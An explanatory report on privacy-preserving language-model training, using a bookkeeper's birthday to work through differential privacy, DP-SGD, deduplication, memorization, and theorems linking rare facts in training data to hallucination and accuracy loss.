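# Privacy-preserving training and factual reliability on rare knowledge in language models

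## What do private training, deduplication and rare facts mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, many of them web pages. In the process it learns facts that it can later state when asked. Some of the documents also contain details about private people. Privacy-preserving training covers several methods for limiting what a finished model can reveal about its training data. The best-known method uses differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that limits the influence of any single record. A simpler measure, deduplication, removes repeated text before training.

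Suppose a retired bookkeeper's birthday, 14 March, appears on exactly one web page, an old gardening club newsletter. A user may have a good reason to ask a model for the date, and the bookkeeper may have an equally good reason to want no model to reveal it. A training program cannot determine from the text whose interest should take priority. If a training method protects the bookkeeper by keeping the model from learning the date, it also keeps the user from getting a correct answer.

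### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares two training runs. One uses a dataset D that contains the newsletter page. The other uses D′, which is the same dataset without that page. Because training involves random choices, each run has a whole range of possible outcomes, each with some probability. In the standard definition, which Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, also use, a training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every set S of outcomes,

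Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) mean stronger privacy.

At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If we ignore the tiny δ, adding the page to the training data can therefore make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. A model that never saw the page can only guess the bookkeeper's birthday. If it guesses evenly over 365 dates, it gives the correct answer, "14 March", with probability 1/365, or 0.27%. Training on the page can raise that probability to at most 7.4/365, or about 2%, so the user still gets a wrong date or no date at least about 98% of the time.

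The same ε allows much larger shifts towards outcomes that were already likely. Suppose the question is only whether the bookkeeper was born in the first half of the year, and a model trained without the page would answer "yes" half the time. Applying the inequality to "no" shows that training on the page could raise the probability of "yes" to as much as 93%. With ε = 2, the model is therefore very unlikely to give the exact date, but in the worst case it can still give a strong hint about the half-year.

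*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), an earlier guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, points out that at ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so the model is useless. They regard values of ε below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong. The parameter δ allows for rare failures of the ε bound. In the worst case, each record has a chance δ of being fully exposed, so a dataset of n records would have δn exposures on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n. The common noise-adding methods do not fail this badly, because when they break the bound for one ε, a looser bound still holds.

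The guarantee holds in the worst case, even against an attacker who has every other record in the dataset and a great deal of computing power, and no series of questions put to the finished model can weaken it. But it limits the influence of each record and does not ensure that a fact will stay secret. If the gardening club's rival also printed the birthday, a model may learn it from the two pages together without breaching the guarantee for either page.

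### What counts as one record

The protection therefore depends on the privacy unit, which is whatever the guarantee treats as one record. In VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP at ε ≤ 2 and released in 2025, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the training pipeline cuts long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so the newsletter might share a sequence with a recipe and a football report. The pipeline also samples some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeat as a separate unit. A page that exists once on the web can thus become several records. The full guarantee covers each copy separately, but only a weaker one, known as group privacy, covers them together.

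Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the practical effect informally in *VaultGemma*, a Google blog post that accompanied the release. They write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. For a birthday, the 2% ceiling worked out above makes "essentially" more precise.

A document-level unit would cover the whole newsletter, however many sequences it fills. A user-level unit covers everything one person contributed, and some data needs a unit at least this large. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) considers phone keyboards, where one user may supply many thousands of training examples and type the same sensitive phrase in several of them. Protecting each example separately leaves such a phrase exposed. Example-level DP also gives weaker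 protection to people who contribute more records, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes.

Even user-level protection has a gap that matters for the bookkeeper, who did not write the newsletter. Datasets sometimes record who wrote or sent a text, but seldom whom it is about. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a family in which several members discuss one relative's illness, each from their own account. The illness then appears in several users' data, so it gets only the weaker group guarantee. Larger units are also harder to use in practice, because private fine-tuning of a large model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. A dataset may easily include that many users but is unlikely to include that many hospitals.

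An ε value means little without the unit of privacy and the definition of neighbouring datasets. An ε of 2 for sequences is a different guarantee from an ε of 2 for users. At a given ε, the guarantee is roughly twice as strong if neighbouring datasets are defined by replacing one record with another instead of adding or removing one.

### One step of DP-SGD

Models normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. For each training example, the program computes a gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the model's error on that example grows fastest, and then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The private version, DP-SGD, comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Each step runs as follows:

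1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N examples enters it independently with probability L/N, so the batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). Short gradients stay as they are, and long ones shrink to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
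5. Divide by L and update the parameters.

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise then hides contributions up to that limit. Without the limit, an unusual page with a large enough gradient would still be detectable, however much noise the algorithm added.

The noise affects rare information much more than common information. With C = 1 and σ = 4, the noise along any one direction is typically about 4. If 1,000 examples in a batch all push the model in the same direction, perhaps because they all mention that Paris is the capital of France, their clipped gradients add up to 1,000, and the noise typically changes that total by less than half a percent. If the newsletter is the only example pushing towards "14 March", it contributes at most 1. In about four steps out of ten, the noise points the opposite way and is larger than that contribution, so the update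 moves the model away from the correct date.

Privacy loss accumulates over the training steps, so the trainer needs a method of accounting for the total. With σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues proved a total ε of about 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training run because its bound was looser.

VaultGemma used far less noise per step, with σ at about 0.61, so a single clipped example is larger than the typical noise in the step where it appears. Over the whole run, however, the noise is much larger than the example's contribution. The model trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, a given sequence appears in roughly four batches and contributes at most about 4C in total. Random noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, and after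 100,000 steps it reaches about 194C along any given direction. A thousand sequences whose gradients point the same way would contribute about 4,000C, roughly twenty times the noise.

This rough arithmetic treats all steps as equally large and assumes that an example pushes the model in the same direction each time. If anything, it overstates the birthday's influence, because the limit C applies to the gradient of the whole sequence, which includes the recipe, the football report and everything else in the 1,024 tokens.

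### Repeated text, and two kinds of memorization

Deduplication removes repeated text from the dataset and doesn't change the training algorithm. Exact deduplication finds passages that match character for character and keeps one copy. Near deduplication also removes copies with small differences, such as a changed footer or a corrected typing error. Deduplication is used as a privacy measure because models tend to reproduce text they have seen often. According to *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), the rate at which a model regenerates a sequence rises more than proportionally with the number of copies in the training data.

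Deduplication does very little for the bookkeeper. If ten sites have copied the newsletter, it reduces ten copies to one but doesn't limit what the model may learn from the remaining copy. If the newsletter was already unique, deduplication leaves it unchanged. Two differently worded pages that both give the birthday are not duplicates, so the number of times a fact occurs can differ from the number of times a text occurs.

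Word-for-word reproduction of this kind is called verbatim memorization. The usual test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the original text. The *VaultGemma* report describes such a test on about a million training samples, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. A continuation that differed from the target by up to 10% counted as approximate memorization. The test detected no memorization of either kind, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without DP showed some. However, a sample drawn evenly from web-scale data consists mostly of text with few copies, so the result reveals little about passages that occur many times.

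Label memorization means that a model predicts an example correctly only because the example was in its training data. A model that answers "14 March" after training on the newsletter, but would only have been guessing without it, has memorized the label even if it cannot reproduce a single sentence of the page.

Answering questions about a fact and reciting a passage are therefore separate abilities. VaultGemma, which showed no detectable recitation, still scored 11.24% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A model might also complete the newsletter's sentence from its first half but fail to give the birthday when a user asks for it in other words. A filter that blocks long copied passages would not stop a model from giving out the date, and a model that passes a recitation test may still be able to give it.

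### Rare facts and wrong answers

A rare fact appears in only a few training records, and a singleton appears exactly once. The bookkeeper's birthday is a singleton. It is also an arbitrary fact, meaning that a model can't work it out from patterns in other facts. A model can infer the plural of an unfamiliar noun from thousands of other nouns, but it can't infer this birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Einstein's birthday appears in many places and models seldom get it wrong, while another person's may appear only in a single newspaper obituary.

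When a model lacks such a fact, it often hallucinates, meaning it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. For any person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates that look as plausible as the right one.

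Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, define calibration as a match between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Good calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to each possible birthday of an unknown person is perfectly calibrated, but if it then states one of those dates, it will nearly always be wrong.

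The model could instead abstain by answering "I don't know". According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research, hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. For the bookkeeper, that would be the best outcome compatible with privacy. The user would learn nothing but would not be given a false date.

Privately trained models do not seem to simply omit facts they failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that their models stated incorrect things instead. How much factual reliability does a model lose when its training protects single records, and can anything recover it? The inequality gives part of the answer for a birthday in one record, since at ε = 2 no training algorithm can teach the model that date reliably. The inequality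 is far less restrictive for a birthday in fifty or five hundred records, but it only sets an upper limit on what the model can learn, and DP-SGD may stay well below that limit.

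## Why do language models err most on rare facts?

Even without privacy protection, a language model would probably get the bookkeeper's birthday wrong. A fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can state it reliably, and no training set covers everything that users ask about. Ordinary training already works badly for facts that appear only a few times, and any accuracy lost to private training adds to that weakness.

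### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents that support an answer. They counted these documents in 2.1 terabytes of training text using entity linking, in which a program recognises the people, places and things named in a text and matches each to an entry in a reference database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A search for fixed phrases would miss most supporting documents because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

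The count of relevant documents is rough. In a manual check of 300 questions, each paired with one of its "relevant" documents, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. A question with ten relevant documents may therefore have only about three that answer it.

Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

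Questions about rare facts are unlikely to be harder in themselves, because people who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, a collection of web text. For the second run, they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every relevant document, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

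Collecting more text seemed unlikely to help much, because different web collections covered mostly the same facts and making a dataset five times larger usually brought only small gains. Larger models did better. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B. This is a rough estimate, since the figure varied with the dataset and model family, and the same paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example.

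### What newer models know

Later work on models with public training data has found the same relation. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked OLMo, an open model, across six checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The probability of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. This held across languages and from early in training.

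The relation between frequency and accuracy has exceptions. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the two for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. Yet the model reached 84% accuracy on the constellations of stars, with each star and its constellation appearing together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. The stars' names may help, since Alpha Centauri, for example, is in Centaurus, whereas a person's name gives no clue to their birthday.

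For the strongest models, the forecast of 10^18 parameters now looks far too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed four million responses from 13 models and separated facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but failed to produce. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark. Many of their errors were failures of recall, which disproportionately affected rare facts. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of these failures.

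Storage is thus no longer the main obstacle for facts like those in that benchmark, but models can still fail to state them correctly. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 71% correctly and about 28% wrongly. GPT-5 answered 49% correctly and about 44% wrongly.

Model size and fact frequency affect recall regularly enough that researchers now build on the relationship. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines the two in one formula for factual recall, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their knowledge of obscure facts. Larger models know rarer facts, but within any one model, accuracy still tends to fall as facts become rarer. Benchmarks probably understate the problem for singletons, since question writers must first find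 a source for the answer, and they are much more likely to find an encyclopedia than a gardening club newsletter.

### Gaining and losing a fact during training

Why does a model learn so little from seeing a fact once? In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo from saved checkpoints and added 120 invented passages to the data. The passages contained facts that could not have appeared in the earlier training data, such as the fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. The model saw a third of the passages once, a third ten times in the same wording, and a third in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between encounters. At every step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage.

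The probability the model assigned to a fact jumped after each encounter with it, then sank as training continued on other text. When the next encounter came soon enough, the gains added up. The model with seven billion parameters gained more per encounter than the one with one billion, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that large datasets help mainly because they contain more encounters with more facts, not because models learn faster as training continues.

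The share of the gain that the models retained fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the last encounter grew tenfold. For the larger model, that amount was typically about a fifth of the original gain. Extrapolating the fitted lines to zero puts complete forgetting between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the last encounter.

Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between encounters with a fact at which a model can still learn it. At longer intervals, the model loses each gain before the next encounter, so training for longer doesn't help unless the fact appears more often. In a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, the size of VaultGemma's, a fact would need roughly 11 to 180 evenly spaced appearances to stay within the threshold.

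That range is only a rough guide. The experiment followed the models for about six billion tokens after the last invented passage, so the lines extend at least ten times beyond the data. The threshold also depends on the training set-up. With batches one-sixteenth the size, it fell to between two and nine billion tokens. The researchers measured probabilities, not whether the model would answer questions correctly.

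The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of gradients. The expected gradient signal for a fact is proportional to its share of the training data, and updates from common text often overwrite the few updates that a rare fact receives. A model encounters a singleton only once, so how much it retains depends largely on when that happens. It would retain more from a newsletter seen near the end of training than from the same newsletter seen near the beginning.

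### Estimating what the data leaves out

Even a model with perfect memory would lack every fact absent from its training data. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is a way to judge the size of this gap from that data.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person. We can estimate the probability that the next mention will be of somebody new by removing one of the 1,000 mentions at random and checking whether the same person appears in the other 999. The person will be absent in 200 cases out of 1,000, so the estimate is 20%. Statisticians call the probability being estimated the missing mass, which is the share of all future mentions that will concern people absent from the data.

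The estimate quickly becomes accurate as mentions accumulate. With a million independent mentions, it falls within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues take from McAllester and Ortiz.

### The singleton-rate theorem

Kalai and colleagues used this estimate to derive a lower limit on hallucination. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers and exactly one correct answer, which is drawn at random, independently of every other question. The training data consists of N examples, each pairing a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know", both of which count as valid.

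The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples (not the number of different facts). If the other 800 mentions in the birthday example concern 80 people with ten mentions each, the singletons make up 71% of the people, but the singleton rate is still 20%.

Let err be the probability that the trained model gives a false answer to a question drawn with the same frequencies as in training. For any training algorithm, with at least 99% probability,

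err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m.

The terms subtracted from the singleton rate have these meanings:

- E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. The 2 above it stands for the two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know".
- The term with N allows for chance in the sample. It shrinks as the dataset grows.
- m measures miscalibration. Take all the question-and-answer pairs in which the model gives the answer a probability above 1/E. m is the difference between the total probability of these pairs under the model and their total probability in the source of the training data. (The original papers write δ for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy.)

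The theorem also has an upper bound. An efficient algorithm exists that produces a calibrated model, with m = 0, for which, again with at least 99% probability,

err ≤ sr − sr/(E′ + 1) + 13/√N.

Here E′ is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses the rest, and the term sr/(E′ + 1) accounts for lucky guesses. For calibrated models and large datasets, the lower bound is therefore close to the best any algorithm can achieve.

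The proof uses the model as a checker, which accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The checker is tested on an equal mix of valid responses and random wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when answering is at least twice the checker's error rate, minus the terms 2/E and m. If a person never appears in the training data, their birthday has no effect on training, so on average the checker does no better than a coin toss on such people and is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives one, so the whole missing mass turns into errors. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

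Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. The term 2/E is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the sampling term is 0.5 points, so a calibrated model must get at least 18.9% of birthday questions wrong, while the algorithm that memorizes and guesses gets at most 20.0% wrong. With a million examples, the sampling term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%. With 100,000 examples, the formula no longer gives a minimum above zero.

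These unavoidable errors concern people missing from the data, not the singletons. The algorithm in the upper bound memorizes all its training data, including the newsletter, so it would answer the bookkeeper's question correctly. In the theorem, singletons only indicate how much the data leaves out. A real model that has forgotten its singletons will make additional errors on them.

### What the theorem assumes

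Calibration is the most important assumption. Suppose the training data always contains a date, and a model memorizes all of it but outputs "I don't know" for anyone the data doesn't cover. This model never outputs a false statement, but it is badly calibrated because it gives "I don't know" a probability of one where the data would have contained a date. In the 20% case, its m is also 20%, and the lower bound falls to zero.

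Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make the model calibrated. Its objective rewards the model for giving high probability to the text that follows. If the answers above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's score, so training would not yet have reached an optimum. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training with rewards. The theorem thus applies to freshly pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, although scoring rules that reward guessing discourage this.

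The theorem also assumes that the training data has no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that users ask about things as often as the training data mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these assumptions don't hold.

Models tend to err less on facts that are common or follow a pattern. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in web text, so the singleton rate is near zero, the bound is uninformative, and models seldom get capitals wrong. But a low singleton rate does not guarantee good answers. The title of a published article usually appears on several web pages, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that neural networks store such lists poorly compared with databases, rather than a gap in the data.

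### Experiments with controlled rarity

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns tested an earlier version of the theorem, first on bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data consisted of 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They varied how often statements repeated to move the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%.

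The slope is about one half instead of one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

They then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the models overconfident by counting some training statements twice. Counting 312 statements twice, about 6% of the training set in that experiment, halved hallucination in some settings. The effect disappeared as the share approached 100%, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

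Results for neural networks were less uniform. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%.

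This method makes a model state well-learned facts more often and uncertain ones less often. It helps when a model writes freely, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. After the intervention, T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, while with ordinary training it kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random. They suggest that repeating singletons might work better but did not test this.

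### Does giving up calibration solve the problem?

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that poor calibration alone is not enough to avoid hallucination, although the theorem seems to leave that possibility open. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. If the training data is entirely true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. Their main result is the converse, that any model that innovates at all will also hallucinate with high probability, whatever its calibration.

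The argument assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that the data give no hint as to which unseen statements are true. If at most one unseen statement in a thousand can be true, a model that gives some probability to an unseen statement has at least a 99.9% chance of giving probability to a false one. With 95% confidence, at least 98% of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

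Poor calibration therefore helps only if it stops the model from making new claims, as it does for the model that answers "I don't know" about everyone missing from its data. Overconfidence about the wrong dates does not help, because the model still makes new claims.

Under the same two assumptions, the 2024 bound of Kalai and Vempala weakened as the dataset grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bounds of Das and Srivastava close this gap because they do not depend on dataset size. However, they are much looser when expressed in terms of the missing mass, because they divide it by the number of possible facts plus one. With 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is below 0.02%. The singleton-rate theorem remains far more informative for estimating how often a calibrated model will get birthdays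 wrong.

The result also applies only to arbitrary facts, because it assumes that the data contains no hints. A correct sum that a model has never seen counts as innovation, but a model that has learned arithmetic can compute it. The supporting experiments are small. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the human and AI judges decided only whether each new text could pass as a review, not whether its claims were true.

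## Does accurate learning require memorizing single examples?

The singleton-rate theorem concerns facts missing from the training data, but a privacy method can also cause errors on facts that appear there once, such as the bookkeeper's birthday. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) derives a formula for the total accuracy lost to such errors. The loss can be large when the data contains many rare cases, so users may notice if a training method protects every singleton.

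The work began with a puzzle about classification, the task of giving each picture or text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "bird" or "bus". Neural networks typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, even on tasks where they get only 50–80% of new cases right. They also fit bizarre pictures and pictures with wrong labels. The most accurate networks do this, even though it is a fault in classical learning theory, because fitting a wrong label doesn't help with other cases.

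### A measure of label memorization

Feldman measures memorization by comparing two training runs, much as differential privacy does. Let A be a training algorithm, S a dataset and (xᵢ, yᵢ) its i-th example, where xᵢ is the picture or question and yᵢ its label. The amount by which A memorizes that label is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i].

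Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities reflect the random choices made in training. A value near 1 means the model gets the label right only because that example was in its training data. A value near 0 means including the example made almost no difference, usually because the model could learn the label from the other examples.

Suppose an ordinary model trained on the newsletter gives the bookkeeper's birthday correctly nine times out of ten. If trained without the newsletter, it would be right once in 365 attempts, so the memorization value is almost 0.9. Under differential privacy with ε = 2, the value can't exceed about 0.018.

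### The cost of not fitting a singleton

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of many distinct subpopulations. For example, pictures of birds include different species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The distribution is called long-tailed because a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data.

The simplest version of the model reduces each subpopulation to a single point. Each of the N points gets a frequency chosen at random from a list, and the chosen frequencies are then rescaled to add up to one. The learning algorithm may have access to the list, but not to each point's frequency. A separate random process assigns the labels, so a point's label is independent of its frequency.

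For a training set of n examples, the theorem gives this lower bound on the error of any algorithm:

error ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong).

Here opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve from the same amount of data, and

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point and E denotes an average over the possible frequencies.

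τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared exactly once in n draws. The chance that a point with frequency α appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and the formula averages the frequencies, weighting each by that chance. τ₁ is also the probability that the next test case will be that same point, and a model that has the point wrong will get that test case wrong.

The proof adds up these losses. It splits total error into a part from points in the training set and a part from points outside it. Memorizing every label reduces the first part to zero without making the second worse. Every training point that an algorithm gets wrong therefore adds error on top of the lowest possible total. The full theorem also has terms for points that appear more than once.

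### Useful rarities and worthless outliers

Only some singletons are worth memorizing. In an extreme example from Feldman, half of all cases come from n/2 points with frequency 1/n each, and the other half come from n²/2 points with frequency 1/n² each. With n = 50,000, a point of the first kind will appear about once in the next 50,000 cases, while a point of the second kind will appear about once in 2.5 billion, so remembering its label is practically useless.

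An algorithm given the frequencies could skip all the very rare points and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. But in the training set, the very rare points look the same as the useful rare ones, because each has appeared once. In this example, about 27% of these singletons are useful. An algorithm that does not memorize outliers must also miss the useful rare points, and one that fits only half its training examples is more than 13 percentage points worse than the best possible.

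The same reasoning explains why networks fit wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, using it is the best choice, even though some of these labels will be wrong. The accuracy lost by ignoring the label shrinks in proportion to how doubtful the label is.

The argument depends on the data containing enough points with frequencies near 1/n. If every singleton were as rare as one in 2.5 billion, a model could ignore them all and lose almost no accuracy.

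### How large the loss can be

Feldman calculates the loss for a Zipf distribution, the standard example of a long tail, in which the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on every singleton gets nine out of ten wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the error.

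Even the best possible algorithm has an error of about 15% in this setting, because some subpopulations are missing from the data. By the Good-Turing estimate, a singleton rate of 17% means that about 17% of future cases will come from such subpopulations, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten. The 7 points are additional error from failing to retain what the data contained only once. If the model also failed on everything it had seen twice, the same formula would add about 4 points more.

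Most methods limit memorization rather than forbid it. Feldman also calculates how much accuracy is lost when no example may have a memorization value above one half. With ten labels, the model can then be right on a singleton at most 60% of the time, 10% by chance and 50% through memorization.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
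| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Differential privacy with ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) and a negligible δ reduces accuracy by exactly the same amount, because it can raise a 10% chance to at most 60%. This holds even for a weak form of privacy that protects only the labels.

The added error in the table is modest partly because there are only ten labels. With 365 possible answers, as for birthdays, the same ε limits the chance of a correct answer to 6/365, or 1.6%. The added error in the first row then grows from 1.5 to about 3.6 points, nearly as much as if the model could memorize no singletons.

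### Tests on images

The theory predicts that real networks memorize a substantial share of their training labels, and that memorizing single examples improves accuracy on similar new cases. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested both predictions on three standard image datasets: ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (photographs of many kinds of objects) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

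Measuring memorization directly would mean removing each example in turn and retraining many times, which would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. The researchers instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data and repeated this 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for each of the other datasets. Each picture was missing from about 30% of the runs, so they could compare accuracy on that picture between runs with it and runs without it. They could use the same runs to do this for every picture.

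About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized pictures were therefore slightly more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

The second test gives stronger support. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorized training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test pictures, only one training picture had an effect that large.

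In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs and then retrained the network without the training pictures in them. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. As the theory predicts, the memorized pictures had helped the network classify similar test pictures and almost nothing else. MNIST, whose digits vary little and have thousands of examples each, had only 35 pairs.

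Some of the benefit is an artefact of how the datasets were assembled. Effects above 40 percentage points nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these pairs showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs.

### Keeping more than the label

Memorizing a label is a smaller privacy problem than memorizing everything on a page. However, Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021) that on some tasks an accurate model has to retain the irrelevant details too.

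One of their tasks is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of d random bits. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random length and with some bits corrupted, and the model must predict the next bit of a new example. If the training data include only one example from a subpopulation (a singleton), the model can't determine which bits are corrupted, and it may be tested on any position. It therefore does best by storing the whole example, errors included. As a model's accuracy approaches the best possible, the model must contain almost all the information in its singletons.

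In a second task, examples have d yes-or-no features and are grouped into clusters. Only a few features are fixed within each cluster, and the rest are random, so a single example doesn't reveal which features matter. Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate model must retain information proportional to n × d, the size of the whole dataset, and that most of this information is about features irrelevant to the task. With enough data, a far smaller model would be accurate enough.

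The proofs show that the model contains the information, but not that anyone can extract it. To test extraction, the researchers trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data from the cluster task, then attacked the trained models by querying them. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97% of the bits of the singletons.

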